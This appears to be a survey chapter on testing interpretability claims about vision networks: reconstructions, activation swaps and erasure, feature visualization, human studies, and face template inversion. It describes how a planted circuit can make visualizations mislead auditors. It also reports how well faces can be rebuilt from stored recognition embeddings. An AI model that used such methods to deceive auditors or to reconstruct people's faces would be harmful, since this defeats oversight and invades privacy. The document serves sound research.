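An untrained copy has the same layers as the network under study but random weights. If reconstructions from the copy show a face as well as those from the trained network, the trained layer still contains information about the face, but the result is not evidence that the network learned to represent faces.

He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016), in *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, compared reconstructions from trained and untrained versions of VGG-19. They started from noise and minimised the mismatch in activations, without an image prior. Both networks used average pooling, which keeps the mean of each window instead of the maximum. The untrained network's weights were random, with a standard deviation of about 0.015.

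The untrained network gave better reconstructions than the trained one, especially from deeper layers. For photographs of a house, a flamingo and a girl, reconstructions from the trained network's fifth and last pooling layer rarely showed even the contours. At conv5_1, a convolutional layer shortly before that pooling layer, 100 steps on the untrained network gave a better picture than 2,000 steps on the trained one, and running the trained one for 4,000 steps made no difference.

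In this main version, He and colleagues drew several sets of random weights for each layer in turn, reconstructed a photograph of a monkey with each set, and kept the one with the smallest loss. The weights were therefore not purely random, and the selection favours those that are easy to invert. The most impressive series, in which the monkey is photographically accurate from every convolutional and pooling layer, shows the image used to select the weights. But the house, flamingo and girl were not used this way, and other reference images gave similar results.

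He et al. also tested purely random weights on the photograph of the girl. The errors were larger and more variable than with the selected weights, but smaller and less variable than with the trained ones. The comparison uses only one photograph, and they don't specify in the text whether the errors are distances between pixels or between activations. Distances between activations could favour the untrained network, because small weights tend to produce small activations.

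He, Wang and colleagues (2017) provide broader evidence in *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation*. They trained squared-error decoders for VGG16 and AlexNet, this time without selecting the random weights layer by layer. The decoders for random VGG16 learned faster and reached a lower error than those for trained VGG16. On 5,000 validation photographs, the error rose steeply with depth for the trained network but only slowly for the random one. At AlexNet's third convolutional layer, the difference was very small, so the size of the effect depends on the architecture.

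They then left the decoder untrained as well. With a random VGG16, it still reproduced contours in the right places from the first three groups of convolutional layers, but not the colours. So a reconstruction can resemble the photograph even when no part of the system has been trained.

The inversion tool needs a similar check. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) inverts a trained vision transformer with a tool that has some trainable parts. On 185 pet photographs, the untrained tool's reconstructions had almost as much contrast as the trained tool's (6.9% of the input's contrast, against 8.1%). But their correlation with the photographs was 0.009, against 0.217 for the trained tool's, so the structure visible in them was almost unrelated to the input.

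### Discarded, or harder to invert?

He and colleagues suggest two reasons why the trained network is harder to reconstruct from. Training may discard information that classification doesn't need, or it may store information in a form that suits classification but is harder to invert.

Suppose the two-pixel camera's layer has a second unit. With random weights, the two units might output 0.3·x1 − 0.8·x2 and 0.5·x1 + 0.2·x2. The photograph (7, 3) gives −0.3 and 4.1, and no other photograph gives both values. If training then makes both units output x1 + x2, the outputs no longer encode the difference between the pixels, and the minimum-norm reconstruction is (5, 5).

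Training might instead make the units output x1 + x2 and (x1 − x2)/100, which are 10 and 0.04 for this photograph. These outputs still determine x1 and x2, but (5, 5) gives 10 and 0, which is within 0.4% of the target. A search that stops there returns the same wrong picture as before. A decoder could learn to multiply the second output by 100 and recover the photograph.

In *i-RevNet*, Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) built a classifier that discards nothing before its final stage. Each block takes two halves of the activations, a and b, and outputs b and a + F(b), where F is a set of learned convolutions. To recover a, one computes F(b) from the unchanged half and subtracts it. If (a, b) is (7, 3) and F squares its input, the block outputs (3, 16), and 16 − 9 gives back the 7. F itself doesn't have to be invertible. i-RevNet shrinks the grid by moving neighbouring values into additional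 channels, whereas other networks drop values.

The version whose activations are the same size as its input misclassified 26.7% of ImageNet validation photographs, compared with 24.7% for a ResNet-50 of similar size. A version with about six times as many parameters matched the ResNet. Running the first version backwards from its last convolutional activations recovered the photographs with a relative error of 3 × 10⁻⁶. A network therefore doesn't need to discard information in its convolutional layers to classify well.

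Yet this network would be hard to invert by search. For a typical photograph, Jacobsen and colleagues measured how strongly the activations respond to small changes in each of the image's 150,528 independent directions. The top 1,000 directions accounted for 80% of the total squared response, and the top 10,000 for 97%. The average squared response of the directions outside the top 10,000 is therefore about 3,700 times smaller than that of the top 1,000. Plain gradient descent reduces the error in each direction at a rate proportional to the squared response, so it would correct most directions thousands of times more slowly than the top 1,000. The faint second unit of the toy layer causes the same problem.

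That makes the poor optimised pictures from trained VGG-19 weak evidence of information loss. The decoder results are stronger evidence, because a decoder can learn to amplify a faint activation. But He and colleagues stopped training at 200,000 steps, which may have favoured the random network, whose decoder learned faster. Training both decoders until neither improves, and then enlarging them, would show how much of the gap between the networks closes. Any part that closes was due to the difficulty of inversion, while the rest could be due to information loss or the limits of the larger decoders.

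The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that larger decoders improved reconstructions from frozen, trained encoders, but it uses rFID, which is a poor measure of accuracy. Training probably has both effects, and these experiments don't show how much each contributes.

Under either explanation, sharpness doesn't measure what a network has learned. The untrained VGG-19 has learned nothing but gives sharper reconstructions than the trained one, and a network that copied its input would give perfect ones. Training for recognition reduces a network's response to differences between images that don't affect the answer, so reconstructions can get worse as classification improves.

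Differences in input resolution are a problem for rankings of encoders by reconstruction quality. Allakhverdov and colleagues found that encoders with higher input resolution gave better reconstructions, which they attribute to richer representations. Repeating the reconstructions with an untrained copy of each encoder would show how much of the advantage comes from resolution alone.

### Recoverable content that the output doesn't depend on

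Passing all five tests doesn't show that the network uses the reconstructed content. The last convolutional activations of i-RevNet determine every pixel of the photograph, including the pattern on a curtain behind a dog. The final stage averages these activations over positions and reduces them to 1,000 class scores, so a change to the activations may be obvious in the reconstruction but leave the scores the same. On a task with 100 classes, Jacobsen and colleagues could reduce the averaged activations to about 200 directions before classification became much worse.

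*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) shows that the recognisable object in a reconstruction can come from activations that play no part in the network's output. The final activations of the network they used include the 1,000 class scores, along with others that the classifier doesn't read. They combined the scores from one photograph with the unread activations from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first.

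This network misclassified 29.5% of ImageNet validation photographs, close to VGG-19's 28.7%, so it was a competent classifier. A gradient search produced similar pictures for an ordinary ResNet-152, with roughly matching scores. The swapped pictures may be unlike any real photograph, so the scores could still be reliable on normal photographs.

### Testing use by changing the activations

To show that the network uses the disputed content, researchers have to intervene on the activations, and the change should affect only that content. Replacing the whole layer's activations with those from another photograph can't show this, because the network will then necessarily produce its output for the other photograph.

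In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) measured how much of the effect of a misleading visual cue, such as the water behind a waterbird, they could undo at a single layer. They made a copy of each image without the cue and kept only pairs in which removing it lowered the score of the predicted class. Then, at one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's position with those from the copy. If the score is 8 with the cue and 5 without it, a swap that lowers it to 5.3 has undone 90% of the effect.

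Swaps in early layers undid much of the effect. In most pairs, swaps beyond a certain depth did little, and the table gives the median of that depth as a fraction of the network.

| Images | Network | Pairs in which the swap stopped working | Median depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 0.61 |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 93.1% | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 0.66 |
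| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 89.4% | 0.62 |

The cue affected the output in all these pairs, so someone who tried the swap only in a late layer would have wrongly concluded that the network didn't use the cue. In 80% to 89% of pairs, the differences caused by the cue had begun to spread to other positions before the swap stopped working. Wang and Lu conclude only that changing the original position is no longer enough.

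The effect of a swap depends on the layer as well as the position. In the counting transformer that Huang and Chang studied, a probe could read the number of shapes from the answer-collecting token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but swapping that token changed the answer only when done in the final layers. They suggest that the layers in between were still writing new information into the token, which would overwrite the swapped count.

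When no matched image exists, the experimenter can erase the content instead. A common method, LEACE, removes the directions in the activations from which a linear probe could predict a property. However, the network may be able to rebuild the property in later layers. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) erased a measure of an object's spatial extent so that no linear probe could recover it at that point. After one more attention step, the measure was almost as easy to recover as it was without the erasure, because the network could rebuild it from other information. An unchanged output after such an erasure would not show that the network doesn't use the property, so the experimenter should also run a new probe on the later layers.

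Erasing a property can also change the output just by damaging the activations. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) therefore compares each erasure with two controls: removing a random set of directions, and an erasure fitted after shuffling the property values across recordings. An effect counts as evidence that the model uses the property only if it is larger than the effects of the controls.

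*Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026) shows why the comparison matters. Information about the near future was easy to recover from a robot-control model's activations, with up to 89% of its variance explained. The study erased the part that the robot's current state and actions didn't already predict, removing 128 to 192 directions from the visual tokens. This changed the robot's actions almost exactly as much as removing random directions did. The model therefore seems to make little use of the erased information, at least in the linear form that the erasure could remove.

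## Images optimised to excite a single unit

In activation maximisation, the experimenter chooses one unit and searches for an image that makes it respond as strongly as possible. Some of the most widely published pictures from inside image networks were made this way. They look like reconstructions and may contain eyes, fur or a whole face, but unlike reconstruction, the method never uses the activations of a particular photograph.

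### The objective

Write a(x) for the unit's activation when the network processes an image x. The search starts from noise and follows the gradient upwards to increase

a(x) − λR(x)

where R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, mostly maximised a channel, which is the same unit repeated at every position in the grid. One can also maximise a single position or a class score. They got better pictures from class scores than from class probabilities, possibly because the easiest way to raise a probability is to lower the scores of the other classes.

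If a layer outputs x1 + x2, with pixels between 0 and 10, inverting its activation for the photograph (7, 3) means finding an image that gives 10. Activation maximisation instead finds the image with the highest output, which is (10, 10), giving 20, regardless of the photograph. This shows that brightness in both pixels excites the unit, but not whether the layer distinguishes (7, 3) from (5, 5). Inversion addresses that kind of question.

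Unlike inversion, activation maximisation has no target to match. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues found in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024) that optimised images usually excite units far more than any photograph does. These images therefore show how a unit behaves outside its normal range.

### Jitter, waves and learned generators

Without a penalty, the search produces noise and fine patterns that excite the unit but look like nothing recognisable. Olah and colleagues think these patterns are closely related to adversarial examples, and trace them partly to pooling and strided convolutions, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Blurring the image at each step suppresses the noise but also weakens real edges, as a total variation penalty does.

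Jitter, a small random shift of the image at each step, also helps. One-pixel stripes that excite the unit only when they line up with the pooling grid lose their effect when shifted, so the search favours patterns that work in many positions. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps, each with shifts of up to 16 pixels, a rotation of up to 5 degrees and a change in size of up to 5%.

They also made the search adjust the strengths of waves that add up to the image, from broad gradients of brightness to fine stripes, instead of adjusting pixels. Broad waves are much stronger than fine ones in photographs, and the method scales its steps to match. This doesn't move the maxima of the objective, but it changes which one the search reaches. A later method, MACO, fixes the strength of each wave at its value in a typical image and searches only over the waves' positions.

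Learned generators give the most realistic pictures, but as with reconstructions, it is unclear which details came from the network and which came from the generator.

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) report that MACO and the wave method still give repetitive patterns on modern networks. Their method replaces maximisation with a search for an image whose activations in each channel are distributed similarly to those of reference photographs, such as random pictures of a class or the patches that excite a unit most. The search avoids repeated patterns because they would give a channel too many high values. For units inside the network, the method also weights activations by their estimated relevance to the chosen unit. This makes grass, for example, less likely to appear in the picture for a unit that responds to beaks.

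The pictures are clearer, but some of their content comes from the reference photographs. A recognisable object may reflect what those photographs have in common, and the weighting prevents this only if the relevance estimates are accurate.

### Why optimise when there are photographs?

Listing the photographs that excite a unit most is a much simpler way to study it than optimising an image. Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation has the advantage of separating what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause.

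Suppose a unit outputs only the value of the first pixel, x1, but the two pixels are equal in every photograph. The photographs that excite the unit most are bright in both pixels, so they can't show which one matters. A search that starts from (2, 1) raises only the first pixel and ends at (10, 1), which shows that the first pixel matters, provided that the image prior is weak. A generator trained on this camera's photographs can produce only images with equal pixels, so it would return (10, 10), with the irrelevant pixel bright again.

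Olah and colleagues don't recommend relying on one optimised image. In one of their examples, the image contained two eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. They then optimised several images together, with an extra term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, so they revised their guess to fur texture. The photographs that excited the unit broadly confirmed this, and included one of a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur.

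The extra term can introduce unrelated features, such as eyes, so the images need to be compared with photographs. For another unit, the varied images showed cats, foxes and cars, which led Olah and colleagues to doubt that single units are always the right thing to visualise. Google Research's follow-up, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, combines the images with other techniques because the earlier work had not shown how the units connect to what the network does in practice.

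### A circuit that replaces the picture

Geirhos and colleagues call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test images. They built a small circuit into Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, and used it to show that activation maximisation is unreliable in this sense.

The circuit uses two existing units, F, which responds to feathers, and D, which responds to donuts. It adds a classifier E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimised image. Three further units then compute

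B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

where k is a constant at least as large as any activation of D or F. Take k = 100. For a photograph with F = 20 and D = 3, E is 1, so B is 0, C is 20 and A is 20, the same as F. During activation maximisation, E is 0. If F is 2 and D is 5, then C is 0, B is 5 and A is 5, the same as D. Anyone who optimises an image for A will therefore get a donut, although A responds to feathers in photographs.

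The classifier can easily tell optimised images from photographs, because the search starts from noise and its images never come to resemble photographs. It was right on 99.49% of held-out images. Geirhos and colleagues made each unit in the last layer produce the optimised image of another unit, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also made a unit's optimised image show the Mona Lisa by replacing D with a filter whose weights were a copy of the painting.

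A second manipulation, on a ResNet-50, doesn't need a classifier. Geirhos and colleagues added a term to each unit in one layer that stays at zero for every photograph and becomes active only at the much higher activations that optimisation reaches. Optimising an image for any of the 512 units then produced nearly the same picture, and the network's accuracy didn't change. The method also worked on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, where it lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points.

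A regulator therefore shouldn't rely on these pictures to audit a network that someone else trained. The circuit leaves traces, since the pictures for D and F are unchanged and the photographs that excite A most are still of feathers. But a developer could hide these traces too. If the extra term in the ResNet-50 also responded to the top 5% of natural activations, the photographs that excite the unit most would be misleading as well.

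### Do photographs and optimised images activate the same units?

The donut circuit works because photographs and optimised images take different routes through it. To find out whether something similar happens in a network that nobody has manipulated, Geirhos and colleagues optimised images for classes in the last layer of an ordinary Inception-V1. They then compared the activations of these images with those of photographs, layer by layer, using rank correlation. The score for a layer is

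(r_opt − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

Here r_opt is the average correlation between optimised images and photographs of the same class, r_same that between two photographs of the same class, and r_diff that between photographs of different classes. If these were 0.21, 0.30 and 0.20, the score would be 0.1. Comparing all the validation photographs would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the study used ten random classes with ten optimised images each.

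The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, the activations for an image optimised for a class differed from those for photographs of that class about as much as the activations for a photograph of something else did.

This doesn't seem to happen simply because the network wasn't trained on such images. Geirhos and colleagues recomputed r_same and r_diff with two other sets of photographs, one of which contained no ImageNet classes. In most layers, photographs of the same class from those sets still produced much more similar activations than optimised images and ImageNet photographs did.

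Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the optimised images don't explain how the network processes photographs. Olah and colleagues' argument would predict some of the difference, since an image that isolates what excites the unit should lack the background that photographs of a class share. The correlations also compare activations position by position, so an image filled with repeated parts may have a low correlation even if the parts are right. Averaging each channel over positions before comparing would show how much this matters. But a correlation near 0 in the middle layers is hard to reconcile with the idea that an optimised image contains the parts the network uses to recognise the class.

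For an ordinary network, then, we can trust such an image to excite its unit, but we can't assume that photographs excite the unit in the same way. The result comes from one network and one version of the method, so other networks may do better. Even a good score wouldn't show which part of the image the unit responds to. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and a unit responds only to the grass, a realistic picture of a cow on grass would still score well.

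### What a function's extremes reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also asked when the images that excite a unit most and least are enough to predict its response to other images. Their theorem treats the unit as a function f whose inputs and output lie between 0 and 1. The user receives the two extreme images and the unit's activation for each, f_min and f_max, and may use any rule to predict f for every other image.

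Guessing the midpoint between f_min and f_max is wrong by at most half the range. By the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller maximum error for neural networks in general. For any f and any rule, another network has the same extreme images and activations, but the rule's prediction for that network is wrong by at least half the range on some image.

The two-pixel camera, with pixels now between 0 and 1, shows why. Suppose one unit outputs x1 and another outputs 1 − x2. Both reach their minimum of 0 for (0, 1) and their maximum of 1 for (1, 0), so these can serve as the extreme images for both units. For (1, 1), however, the first unit outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. A user who has only the extreme images can't tell which unit they came from, so any prediction for (1, 1) is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the units.

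Knowing more about the function helps surprisingly little, as the table shows.

| What the user knows about f | Error that no rule can rule out | Can the user tell whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it is a neural network | Half the range | No |
| It is a network trained to minimise its average error | Half the range | No |
| It never falls as the inputs rise, or never rises | Half the range | No |
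| It is convex (curves only upwards) | A quarter of the range | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | Half the range, for some functions | Not always |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | None | Yes |

Knowing a limit on how steeply f can change helps only if that limit is small. Geirhos and colleagues say the argument also applies to using the few photographs that most excite the unit instead of optimised images.

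These worst-case results cover every possible image, including noise that no user cares about, so they don't show how often training produces a unit whose extremes mislead people about photographs. Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open but point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. They also found that, among 84 units, people understood a unit slightly better if its gradient changed direction less in the first steps of the search. They found no such relationship for a broader measure of how straight the search path was.

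### How well do the pictures help people?

The theorem doesn't rule out that optimised images are useful in practice, and experiments with people can measure how useful they are. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested the images of Olah and colleagues on Inception-V1. Participants saw nine images that strongly excited a unit and nine that did the opposite. They then chose which of two new photographs excited the unit strongly, so guessing would be right half the time.

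The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time when the examples were optimised images and 92% of the time when they were photographs. They also answered nearly four seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, the figures were 72% and 91%. Experts did no better than other people, and choosing units known for their clear pictures made no significant difference.

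One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage as examples when the questions also use photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that users mostly want to know how a network handles natural images, which is a good reason to prefer photographs for studying that. The absolute scores are less informative than the comparison, because the two new photographs came from opposite ends of the unit's range, which made the task as easy as possible.

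The test also didn't address the main argument for optimised images, which is that they isolate what causes a unit to activate. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) therefore asked people to predict how changing an image would affect a unit's activation. They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different place. One square reduced the unit's activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose which copy excited the unit more. There were five groups of 50 online participants, and each group saw different examples, or none.

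| Examples shown | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Optimised images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture, or photographs blurred outside the key patch | 66% to 67% |
| None | 60% |

Optimised images gave no advantage over photographs here, although they should have if they isolated causes better. Even the improvement over no examples was small. A simple rule, choosing the copy in which the square hides less of the main object, was right 63% of the time. The two lead researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants.

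The squares were all the same size, so a square over a dog's eye would also hide part of its face. A finer test might still reveal an advantage for optimised images, but for now the claim that they help people identify causes lacks experimental support.

### Six vision transformers

Both experiments used an old convolutional network. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) studied six vision transformers, including encoders that many newer systems use. It showed that the earlier task, in which people chose between two photographs, can inflate scores. When the examples that most excited a unit were replaced with photographs from the middle of its range, people still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could use the examples that did not excite the unit to rule out one photograph.

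Colin and colleagues gave people tasks without that shortcut. They also studied features from a sparse autoencoder instead of single units. A sparse autoencoder is a network that expresses activations as a combination of a few directions, each ideally representing one concept. For each feature, participants saw an optimised image, nine photographs that excited it, and heatmaps of where it was active. They then either clicked on a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active or described the feature in words. The analysis covered 377 people.

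| Model | Location score (50 is chance) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained with labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, trained with labels | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People understood the features of all four newer encoders less well than those of ViT-B, the label-trained model of the same size. They were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, even though they were worst at locating those features and agreed least about them. A user's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether they have understood a feature.

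Neither ImageNet accuracy nor performance on two other visual tasks significantly predicted how well people understood a model's features, but with only six models, this is weak evidence of no relationship. Features active in small regions were easier to understand. The rank correlation was 0.91 with the location score, although both measurements relied on the same kind of heatmap, and 0.82 with agreement between descriptions, which was scored without heatmaps.

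The study shows that people can misunderstand a feature in these encoders even when they see the optimised image, the photographs and the heatmaps together. Because participants always saw all three, we can't tell from the study how much the optimised image contributed.

### Which check to run first

An optimised image is evidence that a particular pattern excites a unit, given the regularisers used. It is a reasonable source of guesses about the unit, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend using such images to explore a network but not to confirm a claim. They are poor evidence about what a layer retains. A unit whose optimised image is a face may respond equally to everyone's face. A layer may also encode identity in combinations of units, even if no single unit's image resembles a face.

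The first check should be to run a large set of photographs through the network and compare those that excite the unit most with the optimised image. This takes little effort and would expose the donut circuit, and in the human experiments photographs were at least as informative as optimised images. If the photographs and the optimised image show different things, the optimised image shouldn't be used to describe how the unit normally behaves.

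If the optimised image and the photographs that strongly excite the unit show the same thing, the experimenter can edit the photographs to find out which part matters. Suppose both show dogs' faces, and the unit's activation for one photograph is 8. If the activation is still 7.5 with the eyes covered but falls to 2 when smooth skin replaces the fur, the unit depends mainly on the fur in that photograph. Testing the same edits on other photographs, along with pictures of fur without a dog, would show whether this holds more generally.

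## Judging a claim that a layer retains identity

Face recognition embeddings are the clearest case of a layer that retains identity, because the network is trained on many photographs of each person to give the same person similar embeddings, whatever the pose or lighting, and different people dissimilar ones. To check whether two photographs show the same person, the system computes the cosine similarity of their embeddings and accepts the pair if the similarity reaches a threshold. If this works for people outside the training set, it shows, without any reconstruction, that the embeddings contain information about identity and that the system uses it.

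A reconstruction can also show whether other recognisers and people can tell who it depicts. Template inversion attempts to reconstruct recognisable people from stored embeddings, which the security literature calls templates. Since we already know that these embeddings contain identity, the experiments are also a good test of the scoring methods. Those methods can then be useful for layers where we don't know whether identity is retained, such as those in CLIP, DINO and other general encoders.

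### How to score a reconstructed face

When an experimenter reconstructs a face from the embedding of one photograph, a match according to the recogniser that produced the embedding is weak evidence that the layer retains identity. Many methods adjust the picture, or train a decoder, until that recogniser gives the picture the right embedding, so the match is partly a product of the optimisation. A match according to a separate recogniser that was not used to make the picture is better evidence.

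The reconstruction should be compared with a different photograph of the person. It could match the original photograph only because the embedding recorded the hairstyle, expression or glasses in it.

The experimenter sets the threshold using pairs of photographs of different people. For a false accept rate of 0.1%, it is the similarity that only one such pair in 1,000 reaches. In *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*, Mai, Cao and colleagues (2017) used FaceNet, a widely used recogniser, with a threshold of 0.51 for a false accept rate of 0.1% and 0.38 for 1%. A reconstruction with a similarity of 0.45 would pass at 1% but fail at 0.1%.

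Even a false accept rate of 0.1% is less strict than it sounds. LFW, the test set behind those thresholds, has photographs of 5,749 people. With one photograph of each, a face would match about 57 strangers on average at 1% and about 6 at 0.1%. The rate also usually refers to random pairs, many of which differ in sex or age. If half the pairs differ in sex and the recogniser never confuses those, an overall rate of 0.1% means a rate of 0.2% among people of the same sex.

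The false accept rate describes real photographs, but generated faces may match strangers more often. The experimenter also needs an impostor baseline, which is how often reconstructions match the wrong person. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) provide one in *GMoE-FTI* by giving FaceNet embeddings to four older inversion methods built for ArcFace, another recogniser. The methods still produced faces, but only 0.94% to 1.00% of these matched the original photograph at a false accept rate of 1%, and 0.06% to 0.11% at 0.1%, about the same as for photographs of strangers.

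The baseline can be much further above the nominal rate. Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, fed one recogniser's embeddings into a generator built for a different recogniser, without translating them first. At a nominal rate of 1%, other recognisers accepted an average of 7.5% of the resulting faces, so the study's success rates have to exceed 7.5%.

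### Template inversion from 2017 to 2026

Mai and colleagues trained a decoder to turn FaceNet's 128-number embeddings into faces. They had no access to FaceNet's weights and used no photographs of the people whose embeddings they inverted. On LFW, at a false accept rate of 0.1%, 95.20% of the reconstructions matched the original photograph and 58.05% matched a different photograph of the same person. On FRGC v2.0, a set of frontal photographs, the figures were 73.76% and 38.39%. They tested for matches with FaceNet itself, but they trained the decoder by comparing pixels and the activations of an ordinary image classifier, so training did not directly reward a match in FaceNet.

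More recent methods mostly rely on a ready-made face generator. In *DiffMI*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for starting noise from which a diffusion model would produce a face with the target embedding. They inverted four recognisers, including DCTDP and PartialFace, which were designed to resist inversion, and tested on 1,000 LFW photographs of 100 people. They set each recogniser's threshold where false accepts and false rejects are equally common, so the false accept rate can differ between recognisers.

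The paper's headline success rate for PartialFace, 84.42%, is an average over all four recognisers, including PartialFace itself. Excluding each recogniser's own score, the average is 79.6% for PartialFace, 93.1% for ArcFace, 90.7% for DCTDP and 66.5% for FaceNet, the oldest of the four. FaceNet's embeddings were the hardest to invert with this method, but that doesn't show that they contain less information about identity.

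Han and colleagues trained a small network to translate embeddings into the input format of an existing diffusion model. They tested it on 1,000 CelebA-HQ photographs with four recognisers that had no part in the reconstruction. At a false accept rate of 1%, the success rates for one target, IRSE50, were 99.2%, 93.8%, 76.1% and 65.7%. The pictures were the same each time, so the choice of recogniser alone changed the result by 33.5 percentage points. On 500 LFW photographs, the rates ranged from 45.4% to 88.0%.

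*LBFTI* (Shen, Gan and colleagues, 2026) uses separate small generators for the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and skin, and a larger one to combine their output. Training rewards reconstructions that match in the target recogniser, so a second recogniser gives a better test. ElasticFace matched 94.08% of the reconstructions from ArcFace embeddings of LFW photographs to a different photograph of the same person, at a false accept rate of 0.1%. On AgeDB, which shows each person at widely different ages, it matched only 24.88%. Real photographs of one person are also harder to match across large age gaps, so the 24.88% would be easier to interpret alongside the rate for real pairs.

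Shen and colleagues trained *GMoE-FTI* on embeddings from five recognisers, aiming to invert embeddings without knowing which recogniser produced them. On LFW at 0.1%, 57.20% of its reconstructions from ArcFace embeddings matched a different photograph, compared with 16.75% for AdaFace, which was not among the five. The AdaFace rate is low, but the older methods scored 0.04% or less on the same embeddings.

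| Study | Embedding | Test set | Recogniser used for matching | False accept rate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mai and colleagues | FaceNet | LFW | FaceNet | 0.1% | 58.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | PartialFace | LFW | Three others | Set by equal error | 75.4% to 85.4% |
| Han and colleagues | IRSE50 | CelebA-HQ | Four others | 1% | 65.7% to 99.2% |
| Shen and colleagues (*LBFTI*) | ArcFace | LFW | ElasticFace | 0.1% | 94.1% |
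| Shen and colleagues (*LBFTI*) | ArcFace | AgeDB | ElasticFace | 0.1% | 24.9% |
| Shen and colleagues (*GMoE-FTI*) | ArcFace | LFW | ArcFace | 0.1% | 57.2% |

The success rates are for matches against a different photograph of the person, though Han and colleagues don't specify which photograph they used. The rise on LFW from 58.1% to 94.1% isn't a clean measure of progress, because the embedding and the matching recogniser both changed. But at least on LFW, someone with only a person's ArcFace embedding can now usually produce a face that another recogniser accepts as that person.

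### How a loose threshold raises the score

*LBFTI* compares different ways of scoring the same reconstructions. Shen and colleagues inverted ArcFace embeddings of LFW photographs with their own method and with Adv-StyleGAN3, a 2023 method.

| Matching recogniser | Photograph compared | False accept rate | Adv-StyleGAN3 | LBFTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | Original | 1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
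| ArcFace | Original | 0.1% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| ArcFace | Different | 1% | 92.9% | 98.6% |
| ArcFace | Different | 0.1% | 69.8% | 95.1% |
| ElasticFace | Different | 1% | 72.5% | 98.4% |
| ElasticFace | Different | 0.1% | 35.4% | 94.1% |

Both methods look perfect under the most lenient scoring, but the older one succeeds only about a third of the time under the strictest. The last two rows differ only in the threshold, and the older method's score falls by about half between them, from 72.5% to 35.4%, because many of its faces are similar enough to the person to pass at 1% but not at 0.1%. Such faces carry some information about identity, since a stranger's face would pass only about 1% of the time, but they don't support the claim that the embedding was enough to reconstruct a specific person's face.

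A success rate is almost meaningless without a false accept rate. Results at two thresholds are also useful, because a steep drop in the success rate from the looser threshold to the stricter one means that many of the matches were marginal.

### What identifies the person and what the generator adds

A match is evidence about the features that the recogniser measures, but the picture contains much more. An ArcFace embedding has 512 numbers, or 2,048 bytes at the usual precision. *GMoE-FTI* turns this into a 1024 by 1024 pixel picture with about 3.1 million colour values. Fine details such as pores and single hairs have to come mostly from the generator.

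The background is easier to rule out as evidence about the embedding, because face recognisers normally work on a tightly cropped face and nothing outside the crop can affect the embedding. If a reconstruction shows shoulders and a park, those details came from the generator, which may have inferred them from the face. Han and colleagues also gave their generator the prompt "front portrait of a person" every time, so the frontal pose of the reconstructions isn't evidence about the embedding either.

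A reconstruction can pass machine matching even when the features that people use to recognise a face are wrong. Shen and colleagues show such faces, made by earlier methods, in which the eyes, eyebrows or mouth visibly differ from the original's. Low pixel error around these features is also poor evidence of identity. *GMoE-FTI* reports the error around the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth for the four older methods, which invert ArcFace embeddings well but produce faces from FaceNet embeddings that match no better than strangers' do. For three of the four methods, the error was lower for the FaceNet embeddings. With Adv-StyleGAN3, for example, it was 0.0461 for FaceNet and 0.0665 for ArcFace. This may be because a bland, typical face is fairly close to everyone's.

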